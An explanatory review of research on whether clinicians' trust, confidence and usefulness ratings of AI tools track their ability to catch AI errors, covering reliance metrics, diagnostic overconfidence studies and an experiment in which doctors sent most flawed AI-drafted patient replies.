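# Clinicians' Trust in AI Tools: How Confidence and Usefulness Ratings Relate to Catching AI Errors

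## What trust, confidence and error detection mean, and how they are compared

Clinicians use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to read scans, suggest diagnoses, recommend drug doses and draft replies to patients, and all of these tools make mistakes. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) point out in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* that physicians must still make the final decision, for ethical and legal reasons. Physicians therefore have to notice when the tool is wrong. Hospitals and developers also want to know how well a tool serves its users, and the easy way to find out is to ask them how useful it was, how far they trust it and how confident they are in the decision they made with it.

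A primary care doctor with a full inbox might call an AI-drafted reply to a patient helpful and send it, even though the draft, while polite and clear, is wrong about the patient's medicine. In an experiment with AI-drafted messages, doctors did call flawed drafts helpful and send them. Such a rating may be sincere, since the draft saved the doctor some typing. The question is whether these ratings track clinicians' ability to catch errors.

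Clinicians' ratings of AI tools can differ from measured results even on something as simple to measure as time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of replies drafted by large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload, but objective time savings were inconsistent, and in live pilots nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. Missed errors are harder to measure than time because detecting them requires someone who already knows the right answer.

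### Attitudes, behaviour and ratings

The usual definition of trust comes from research on autopilots and industrial control rooms. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defined it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. In a clinic, trust is a clinician's stated belief that an AI tool, or one piece of its advice, is safe to rely on, so researchers have to measure it by asking. Reliance is whether the clinician then follows, changes or rejects the advice, which researchers can observe directly.

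Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, following a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In this model, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance without fully determining it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of reliance without trust, in which someone distrusts a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option.

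Self-confidence is the clinician's stated certainty that their own judgement is correct. When a doctor and the tool make the same wrong diagnosis, the agreement may well increase both the doctor's self-confidence and their trust in the tool. A usefulness rating is a score for how helpful a tool, draft or explanation was, which includes saved time and tidy wording as well as accuracy. The error detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the clinician rejects or corrects.

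Clinicians' ratings of an AI tool probably do not reliably indicate how many of its errors they catch, because a clinician who has not noticed an error has no reason to rate the tool lower for it. High ratings are therefore to be expected both when a tool makes no errors and when clinicians miss the errors it makes.

People who trust automation more readily do not necessarily catch fewer of its errors. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a "complacency" scale to measure people's general readiness to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while people with low scores detected 18.7%. Lee and See found this surprising and suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can currently do. This is a single laboratory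 result, and it concerns a general disposition rather than a rating of one tool.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Eight of the studies also asked participants how confident they were in their decisions, and four asked how useful they found the advice. The review concluded that such subjective impressions do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. However, the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers. Doctors have years of training and form their own opinions about a case, so experiments with clinicians are needed to determine how far the conclusion applies to them.

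### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways that reliance on automation can go wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the alarm's threshold ignored how rare the condition is. For example, if 1 patient in 100 has a condition, and an alarm sounds for 90% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, only about 1 alarm in 12 is right. A nurse who learns to ignore the alarm will be right most of the time but will eventually miss a patient who has the condition.

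Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without looking for contrary evidence, or in spite of it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* stresses deference to a system even when contrary evidence is available. The bias leads to errors of commission, in which the clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by prescribing a mistaken dose that the tool recommended. It also leads to errors of omission, in which the clinician misses something the tool did not flag, such as a tumour. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found that the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply both when the AI's suggestion was incorrect and when the AI missed a cancer. He rated this evidence as weak because it came from small or non-randomised studies.

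Omissions are harder to study than wrong recommendations, which appear on the screen, where a doctor can dispute them and a researcher can count them. A study that counts only explicit recommendations will record no omissions, and a doctor who rates the usefulness of the flags that appeared is not rating the tool on the flags it missed.

### Counting caught and missed errors

Every piece of advice falls into one of four cells, as long as someone knows the right answer and the tool's silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong.

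| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects or corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | *a*: correct acceptance | *b*: false rejection (under-reliance) |
| Advice is wrong | *c*: missed error (over-reliance) | *d*: caught error |

The error detection rate is *d* / (*c* + *d*). The false rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that the clinician rejects, is *b* / (*a* + *b*).

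An error detection rate, the share of wrong advice that a doctor rejects, means little without her false rejection rate, the share of right advice that she rejects. If a tool gives 80 pieces of right advice and 20 pieces of wrong advice, and a doctor rejects 8 of each, her error detection rate is 40% and her false rejection rate is 10%. If she decides correctly whenever she rejects wrong advice and incorrectly whenever she rejects right advice, she makes 80 right decisions, the same number as the tool alone. A colleague who rejects everything would catch all 20 errors but also reject all 80 pieces of right advice.

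Merging the two rows of the table hides how often people catch AI errors. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

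The four cells also don't show whether the advice changed the doctor's answer, since a doctor who follows right advice may already have had the same answer in mind. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. They set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, because nobody can tell from these whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. Two measures cover the remaining four.

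- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): among cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): among cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the clinician kept his or her own answer.

RSR resembles the error detection rate but treats mistakes shared by the doctor and the AI differently. If a doctor misreads a scan, sees the AI make the same mistake and keeps her answer, the error detection rate counts a missed error. RSR excludes the case because the AI did not cause her mistake. A hospital that relies on human review to stop the tool's mistakes should care about the detection rate, since a shared mistake is no better for the patient. A researcher who wants to know whether the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one needs RSR. In the review by Raees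 and Papangelis, ten studies used the simpler four-cell approach, ten used the approach behind RAIR and RSR, and two used a scheme that names each of the eight combinations separately.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with help from an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews shown. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI's output. RAIR was higher with highlights (38.9% against 29.6%), a difference of borderline statistical significance, while RSR was near 70% in both groups. Average stated trust in the AI was nearly the same, at 4.40 on a seven-point scale with highlights and 4.45 without.

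Explanations can also move the two measures in opposite directions, so reporting RAIR alone can make an explanation look more successful than it was. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations based on example cases had a higher RAIR than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation.

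RSR also needs caution, because a person who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100% without recognising a single error. Küper and colleagues had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions and found an RSR of 85.6%. But RAIR was 10.0%, so the dermatologists also kept about 90% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right. They mostly did not change their minds, although across all the images they relied very slightly more on correct advice than on incorrect advice.

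### Calibration and discrimination

A doctor who diagnoses 100 cases, gets 80 right and reports 80% confidence in every one is well calibrated, because her average confidence matches her accuracy. But her ratings are useless for finding the 20 mistakes, because she gave the wrong diagnoses the same 80% as the right ones. If someone used her ratings to guess which of two randomly chosen diagnoses, one right and one wrong, was the mistake, they would be correct only half the time on average.

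A second doctor also gets 80 right. He reports 95% confidence in 60 cases, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% in the other 40, of which 23 are right. His average confidence is again 80%. But 17 of his 20 mistakes are among the 40 cases he was less sure about, so a colleague who rechecked only those could catch most of his mistakes. If one right and one wrong diagnosis are picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence rating about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. This percentage measures discrimination, which is how well a rating separates right answers or advice from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

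Discrimination can be good even when calibration is very poor. If the second doctor had said 99% instead of 95%, and 90% instead of 57.5%, he would be badly overconfident, with an average confidence of about 95% and an accuracy of 80%. The same 40 cases would still have the lower ratings.

The same distinction applies to trust in a tool. Trust calibration is the match between how much a clinician trusts advice and how often that advice is right. Lee and See separate it from resolution, which is how well differences in trust reflect differences in a machine's capability, and from temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in that capability. A clinician who knows that a tool is right 80% of the time, and trusts each piece of advice accordingly, is well calibrated overall but still can't tell which advice to reject. Catching errors requires discrimination,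 which training does not improve if it only raises or lowers average trust.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to the calibration approach because it presupposes a known right answer, which many real decisions lack. The objection has some force in medicine, where a good treatment plan may be one of several, but less against experiments with planted errors, where researchers deliberately put mistakes into AI output and so have fixed what counts as wrong. Benk and Sokol also observe that studies measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI. If a study labels agreement as trust, its finding that trust goes with agreement is true by definition. To test whether trust tracks error detection, a study has to measure the two separately, by asking clinicians how much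 they trust the AI and observing whether they catch its errors.

### Averages, people and cases

If doctors in a study rate a tool 8 out of 10 for usefulness on average and catch 40% of its errors, the results show that a high rating can coexist with poor detection. That matters to anyone planning to buy the tool because of its rating. But these group averages don't show whether the doctors who gave it a 10 caught fewer errors than those who gave it a 6. Averages are more informative when researchers randomly assign doctors to two versions of a tool. If one version earns higher ratings but no better detection, the feature that raised the ratings did not help doctors catch errors.

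A correlation across people can show whether those who give higher ratings catch fewer errors. Each doctor contributes one rating and one detection rate, and the correlation coefficient *r* summarises how the two are related, from −1 (higher ratings always go with lower detection) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar correlation. Participants who expressed more reliance on an AI system also agreed with its advice more often (*r* = 0.425), and their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But the study measured agreement with any advice, right or wrong. Someone who follows more advice of both kinds has a lower detection rate and a lower false rejection rate, and the correlation cannot separate the benefit from the harm. Even a correlation between ratings and detection would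 not show that trust caused the missed errors, because junior doctors may trust a tool more and also know less, in which case inexperience alone could account for them.

Correlation across cases measures whether a single clinician's trust rating falls when the advice is wrong. It requires a rating for each piece of advice, because a single score at the end of a study cannot show how her trust varied between cases. The simplest summary is her average trust in right advice minus her average trust in wrong advice, which is again a measure of discrimination. This correlation matters most for safety, because a drop in trust could prompt a second look when one is needed.

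The relationship between trust and error detection can differ completely depending on whether it is measured across clinicians or across cases. Suppose one doctor rates their trust in right advice at 9 and in wrong advice at 7, another gives ratings of 5 and 3, and both catch 60% of errors. Across the two doctors, trust is unrelated to detection, because the more trusting doctor catches just as many errors. Across each doctor's cases, however, trust is always two points lower when the advice is wrong. Finding no relationship across clinicians therefore doesn't show that their doubts about individual cases are worthless.

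### What a correlation near zero can establish

Experiments with clinicians tend to be small, because clinicians' time is expensive, and small samples make correlations imprecise. The standard approximation for a 95% interval around an observed correlation, with *n* people, is

tanh( arctanh(*r*) ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3) ).

With 20 people and an observed *r* of 0, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.44 to 0.44. With 86 people it is about −0.21 to 0.21, and narrowing it to ±0.10 takes roughly 385. So if a study of 20 doctors finds no significant correlation between usefulness ratings and error detection, that doesn't show the two are unrelated. Even with an observed *r* of 0, the true correlation could be as large, in either direction, as the 0.425 between stated reliance and agreement.

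A correlation near zero is still informative in a small study. A hospital that wants to use ratings in place of a direct test of error detection needs a strong correlation between the two, perhaps 0.7 or more, and a result near zero with 20 people already makes one that strong implausible. With 86 people, the confidence interval includes only correlations at which ratings account for less than 5% of the differences in detection.

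Those intervals assume that the study measured each person's detection rate well, which is often untrue. A doctor who meets four planted errors can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and much of that score depends on luck. This noise pulls the correlation between ratings and detection towards zero. If chance accounts for half of the variation in detection scores and a fifth of the variation in ratings, a true correlation of −0.5 will appear as about −0.32. The correlation also weakens when ratings bunch together, because if nearly everyone answers 8 or 9, there is little variation to compare with detection. Giving each doctor more cases reduces the effect of luck and makes the comparison across cases more precise. But if 20 doctors each judge 50 cases, the sample for testing whether doctors who give higher ratings catch fewer errors is still 20, not 1,000.

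## Doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses without AI

Experiments on unaided diagnosis compare doctors' confidence in their diagnoses with whether those diagnoses were correct, which gives a baseline for the experiments with AI. If doctors are almost as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, their confidence will probably not be a much better guide when they review an AI's diagnoses.

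### Easier and harder cases

Ashley Meyer and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2013. They gave 118 general internists in the United States four vignettes (short written patient cases), two easier and two harder. Each case unfolded in stages, from the patient's history through the physical examination and general test results to the definitive test. After each stage, the doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive results, they also said what further help they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, a referral or reference material.

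The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) reported that confidence had no association with accuracy or difficulty. This slightly overstates the result, because the drop in confidence was statistically significant, though Meyer and colleagues thought it too small to matter in practice.

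The doctors requested fewer additional tests when they were more confident. The harder cases barely lowered their confidence. They asked for reference materials more often on those cases, but they generally did not seek more tests or consultations, according to *Bold and Wrong*, an article from CRICO, the malpractice insurer of Harvard's hospitals.

A rough calculation suggests that low confidence gives doctors little warning of their errors. Suppose confidence ratings form a bell curve around each of Meyer's two averages, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a doctor seeks help whenever her rating is below 6. The spread and cut-off are invented, but the averages and accuracy rates are Meyer's. She would seek help in about 27% of easier cases and 42% of harder ones. If she sees equal numbers of both, and her confidence is otherwise unrelated to whether she is right, she would seek help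 in 35% of all cases and 37% of the cases she gets wrong. Choosing the same number of cases at random would catch almost as many errors. If she made all those requests on wrong diagnoses, they would cover half of her errors.

Meyer's experiment is better evidence that doctors' confidence responds weakly to difficulty than of how overconfident they usually are. It included only two hard vignettes, too few to represent medicine broadly, and they were extreme, since only about 1 in 17 answers was right. A doctor who rates their confidence at 6.4 out of 10 also doesn't quite mean that they expect to be right 64% of the time.

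### Students, residents and faculty

An older experiment found that when doctors' confidence didn't match their accuracy, they were more often underconfident than overconfident. *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) studied 72 medical students, 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty physicians at three academic medical centres. Confidence and correctness matched when someone was confident and right, or unsure and wrong. Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct* reports that they didn't match in 37% of the residents' cases and 36% of the faculty's. Residents were underconfident in 59% of their mismatches, and faculty in just over 64% of theirs.

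Friedman summarized the results by saying that "we can't count on physicians to know when they're right and when they're wrong." Out of 100 cases, a typical faculty physician would be confident but wrong in about 13 and unsure but right in about 23. For a resident, the figures are about 15 and 22. Years of practice made almost no difference.

A related analysis that included students found a rank correlation between confidence and correctness of only about 0.11. The correlation was 0.12 for students, 0.10 for faculty and 0.04 for residents, the last of which was indistinguishable from zero. Taken together, the three groups leaned towards underconfidence. The scoring may have contributed, because a case counted as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the person's list. A doctor who listed the right disease third and felt unsure of her answer would count as underconfident, even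 though her doubt was reasonable.

Whether doctors appear overconfident or underconfident thus depends a good deal on the cases and the scoring. In both experiments, confidence was only weakly linked to correctness, which matters more for catching errors than whether doctors are overconfident or underconfident overall. Researchers on diagnostic error argue in KevinMD's *How should physicians hear back about their diagnostic errors* (2019) that low confidence may lead to overtesting and high confidence to undertesting. An underconfident doctor is also easier to talk out of a right answer, which is a risk when an AI tool suggests a wrong one.

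### Why doctors might be overconfident

The standard account of the problem is Berner and Graber's *Overconfidence as a Cause of Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (2008). They observe that doctors make most diagnoses quickly and automatically, and that most of these are right. Doctors then underestimate how often the process fails. Berner and Graber put the rate of diagnostic error as high as 15%, but many clinicians "find it inconceivable" that their own rate could be that high, according to Days of Caution's *Overconfident Docs Need Dose of Reality* (2008).

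Lack of feedback is one reason doctors' confidence can fail to match their accuracy. A misdiagnosed patient may recover anyway or go to another hospital, and the first doctor never hears about the error. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, a review of 77 studies, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung (2025) note that without clear feedback, clinicians can carry on as if the feedback had been good. In some of the studies they reviewed, feedback during a training period improved calibration.

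Another cause is early closure, in which the doctor stops searching once a diagnosis seems to fit. Aiyer and colleagues describe experiments in which clinicians who received an early diagnostic suggestion found it hard to ignore, felt more confident in it and considered fewer alternatives. More information does not necessarily help. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026) describes a classic study by Oskamp in which clinicians assessed a single patient in stages. Their confidence rose substantially with each new batch of information, but their accuracy improved only modestly.

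The remedies that work seem to be specific. In the research that Aiyer and colleagues cite, explicitly asking clinicians to consider alternatives improved both accuracy and calibration, but simply asking them to reflect, or sending them on a course, did not seem to. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026), an article on clinical reasoning with AI, goes further and argues that a decade of evidence has undone the rationale for teaching reflection as a general skill.

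According to HealthDay's *Doctors overestimate ability to make right diagnosis*, Berner and Graber also claim in their review that most diagnostic errors occur when the doctor is not uncertain, because uncertain doctors tend to seek expert help. This could be true even if doctors' confidence were a good guide to their accuracy. Suppose a doctor is confident in 90 diagnoses, 9 of them wrong, and unsure of 10, 5 of them wrong. Most of her errors come from confident diagnoses because most of her diagnoses are confident, but her unsure diagnoses are five times as likely to be wrong.

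### How much information confidence carries

Several recent studies measured this directly. In the preprint *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier research mostly asked whether doctors were overconfident and neglected how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They also suspected that unrepresentative cases had exaggerated overconfidence. They had 52 French general practitioners, emergency physicians and neurologists judge 60 vignettes of patients with acute headaches. Half of the vignettes contained at least one "red flag", such as fever or a stiff neck, that made the case urgent under official guidelines. The doctors chose "urgent" or "non-urgent" and marked their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty).

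The doctors were right 78.6% of the time and 87.5% confident on average, so they were overconfident by about 9 points, much less than Meyer's harder cases would suggest. Their confidence was also higher when they were right, by a median of 4 points. Lakhlifi and colleagues call this relatively good insight, which seems generous. The doctors' confidence averaged 87.7% when they correctly judged a case non-urgent and 84.2% when they gave the same answer but had missed a red flag. That 3.5-point difference is detectable across thousands of decisions, but a doctor would hardly notice it in herself.

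Case difficulty again affected accuracy more than confidence. Median accuracy was 57.7% for vignettes with a single red flag and about 87% for those with none or several, but the number of red flags had no significant effect on confidence. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Accuracy fell from 70% on the case participants found easiest to 35% on the one they found hardest, while average confidence fell from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10.

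Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, tested nearly 70 medical students, dermatology residents and board-certified dermatologists on 50 images of skin conditions. For each image, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence, and decided whether to do nothing, order tests, consult someone or treat. The study measured how each person's confidence correlated with whether their diagnoses were correct and with what they decided to do next.

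| | Students | Residents | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 14.8 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Confidence and correctness | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Confidence and the choice to act or do nothing | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.35 on this measure means roughly that when a dermatologist gave different confidence ratings to a right and a wrong diagnosis, the right one was rated higher about two times in three. For students, it was rated higher only slightly more than half the time. Experience therefore helped here, unlike in Friedman's study, but the groups were small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Confidence was still a poor guide in some dangerous cases. Across the ten melanoma images, participants both missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing 12.1% of the time.

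The link between confidence and accuracy is weaker still when comparing one doctor with another. In *Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims* (2025), the correlations between average confidence and diagnostic score were 0.24, 0.42 and 0.13 in three teaching groups of general practitioners and residents. None was statistically significant, but all were positive and the groups were small. Pooling them gives a correlation of roughly 0.24, with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.44. More confident doctors may therefore be slightly better diagnosticians, but the correlation is too weak to identify good diagnosticians by their confidence.

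The most favourable recent result concerns knowledge questions rather than diagnosis. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* (2026) reports that anaesthesiology residents were underconfident overall. They were right in 90.8% of the answers they were confident about and 63.3% of those they were not. Still, they were confident in about three in ten of their wrong answers, and half of the residents made at least one such error.

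These studies suggest that doctors are less overconfident than older research indicated, but they don't refute that research. Doctors' confidence is somewhat related to whether they are correct, and their overconfidence on ordinary cases may be closer to 5 or 10 points than to 50. However, Aiyer and colleagues found limited evidence of good calibration in the 33 studies that analysed it, and they did not grade the quality of those studies.

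### From doubt to a request for help

A doctor's doubt about a diagnosis helps catch an error only if the doctor acts on it. Helm's residents had confidence that tracked correctness about as well, statistically, as the dermatologists' did, but it guided their next step much less. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), internal medicine residents found the cases they got right less complex and less effortful than those they got wrong, so they had some sense of when they were struggling. Yet they wanted to consult extra resources in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors sometimes have a good reason not to consult further, because they can be unsure of the diagnosis but sure of what the patient needs next, a distinction that *My confidence in the diagnosis is low* (2026)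 draws in its title.

A doctor who uses an AI tool has to make the same decision about when to look further. If she checks its output only when she feels unsure, errors in her confidence will lead her to check some easy cases needlessly and skip some hard ones. If the tool also struggles with hard cases, its mistakes will be more common where her doubt is least reliable. When she is confidently wrong and the tool is right, she may dismiss its output, as the dermatologists in Küper's experiment usually did.

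Aiyer and colleagues cite two experiments, from 1999 and 2005, in which clinicians were less confident in decisions when they used a decision support system's recommendation than when they did not. Perhaps they turned to the advice because they were unsure, though the advice could also have caused the doubt. An AI answer that appears before the doctor has formed her own view may also raise her confidence and narrow her search, as early suggestions have done with other clinicians. Her confidence would then come partly from the tool she is supposed to be checking.

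## Errors in AI-drafted replies to patients

When a patient sends a message through a patient portal, a secure website, an LLM can draft a reply for the doctor to edit, send unchanged or replace with her own. The doctor often reads the draft before she has worked out her own answer. Primary care physicians get almost 50 electronic messages from patients a day, according to Joshua Biro and Raj Ratwani in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, so many would welcome the help. Biro and Ratwani work at MedStar Health, an American hospital group, where they study how people use medical technology. In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, they and their colleagues tested whether doctors catch the errors in such drafts and asked the doctors what they thought of the drafts.

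### Four flawed drafts in a simulated inbox

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a study of 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. The researchers gave them 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them, though no replies went to real patients.

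- One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, which could confuse the patient or point to a different drug.
- Another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, so a patient who followed it could miss a dose.
- A third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. A clot in the leg can travel to the lungs and kill.
- The fourth answered a message about a sick child with general advice on stomach viruses. The child's symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, as a virus does, but it can be fatal without urgent treatment.

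The researchers scored the doctors on whether their edits removed the error before the reply went out, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. Published summaries of the experiment don't specify how complete a correction had to be, so it is unclear, for example, whether telling the parent to call back if the child got worse would have been enough.

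*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors. Roughly seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in. Overall, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor caught all four.

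The same doctors rated the drafts highly in a survey after the task. Nineteen of the 20 agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 that they were trustworthy and 16 that they reduced cognitive workload. Fifteen called them safe to use, 15 empathetic and 14 accurate.

### High ratings alongside missed errors

Of the 20 doctors, 19 sent at least one error, so at least 17 of the 18 who found the drafts trustworthy did, as did at least 14 of the 15 who called them safe. A hospital that saw only the survey would have had little reason to suspect that most of the errors got through.

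Fourteen of the 18 drafts contained none of the four errors, so a doctor who found those drafts useful could reasonably call the tool helpful, or even accurate on the whole. The safety rating is harder to defend. Drafts can be safe because they contain nothing dangerous or because the doctor will fix whatever is dangerous, but in this experiment two of the drafts played down emergencies, and most of the doctors left the error in each one uncorrected.

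Neither the researchers' account nor the published summaries report whether the doctors who gave higher ratings missed more errors, and the group figures can't answer the question. Of the 15 doctors who called the drafts safe, 14 or 15 sent at least one error, as did four or five of the other five. With only 20 doctors and four flawed drafts, even a doctor-by-doctor comparison would give only a rough answer. It would show almost nothing about the helpfulness rating, because 19 doctors agreed on it.

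The accounts also describe no control group that answered the same messages without AI. Some of the 15 doctors who missed the child's ketoacidosis might have missed it unaided, just as nearly all of the internists in Meyer's experiment got the harder cases wrong. A doctor who hadn't kept up with the vaccination guidance might have written the outdated advice herself. The experiment measures how often doctors stopped flawed drafts in a simulated inbox, but it can't show how many of the errors they sent they would have avoided without AI. The accounts don't give a false rejection rate either, so we don't know how often the doctors made a correct draft worse.

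Biro and Ratwani draw four possible explanations from earlier research. Doctors who expect a particular diagnosis find it harder to think of less likely ones, and they may be less critical of a draft that agrees with them. People also monitor automation less closely as it becomes more reliable, and they may rely on it too heavily, especially when overworked. All four explanations are plausible, but the results don't show which of them mattered. More than one in five drafts in the experiment was flawed. If doctors relax as errors become rarer, those using a more reliable tool in clinics may catch a smaller share of its errors.

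### Omissions in fluent text

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* points out that LLMs write fluently whether or not the content is correct. A doctor therefore can't tell from the quality of the writing which drafts need checking. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because there is no text to compare with what she knows. To fix the ketoacidosis draft, a doctor had to think of diabetes while reading plausible advice about a stomach virus, and notice that the draft didn't mention it.

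*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, gives the same reason why omissions may be especially hard to spot. Time pressure makes the task harder. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) notes that to catch omissions, busy clinicians have to go beyond answering the patient's message and apply other checklists unprompted.

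Biro's results fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the missing ketoacidosis warning, but no more than seven caught any one of the other errors, including a misspelt drug name that was visible on the screen. Biro and Ratwani suggest that developers highlight critical parts of a draft, such as drug names, so that doctors check them. That might help with a misspelling, but software can't highlight a warning that is missing from the draft. A separate program that looks for gaps might do better. The automatic error checker in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* agreed with physicians' assessments much more often with local context than without it.

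Omissions are common in other AI-written documents too. Biro and Ratwani describe a simulation in which physicians and researchers read 11 scripts of real consultations aloud to two AI note-taking tools. The tools produced 44 draft notes with 127 errors, almost three per note, and omissions were more frequent than invented content.

Human review can remove many errors. *For the record* cites evidence that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, a doctor checking a drafted reply may have only the patient's message and the medical record to go on, whereas a doctor checking a note of her own consultation remembers the conversation. Misheard words in a note also often look odd on the page.

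Some omissions are also harmless. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one fabrication in an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same items, which suggests that many of the items were not critical. The fabrication was a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced left it in.

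### Harm from unedited drafts

An earlier study, *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), estimated how dangerous AI drafts would be if nobody edited them. In 2023, researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to write 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients and, separately, to draft the replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered questions in their own words and later edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send, handling 26 cases at each stage.

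In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the oncologists judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was, as were the drafts about the blood clot and the sick child in Biro's experiment. These figures come from an old model and invented patients. They also include only the dangers the oncologists noticed, so the true share could be higher.

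In Chen's experiment, oncologists also wrote replies without AI. These averaged 34 words, compared with 169 for the AI drafts and 160 for the edited drafts. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the replies doctors wrote themselves. Agreement between doctors rose from a Cohen's kappa of 0.10 when they wrote alone to 0.52 when they edited drafts, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

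Greater consistency can be a benefit, and the AI drafts contained more patient education than the doctors' own replies. But the drafts were less likely to tell the patient to come in for an examination, whether urgently or not. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors had adopted the AI's judgment of the case instead of using the drafts to express their own. The doctors felt that the drafts made them more efficient in 76.9% of the assessments, but this rating doesn't show whether they saved time by typing less or by thinking less about the patient.

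### Use and editing of drafts in practice

Research on drafted replies has relied heavily on ratings. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, all of which asked people to rate the replies or their effects. The review sorts the common outcome measures into five groups, such as information quality and user preference, but none is the share of wrong drafts that clinicians correct. Its search ended on 5 April 2025, a few weeks before Biro's experiment came out.

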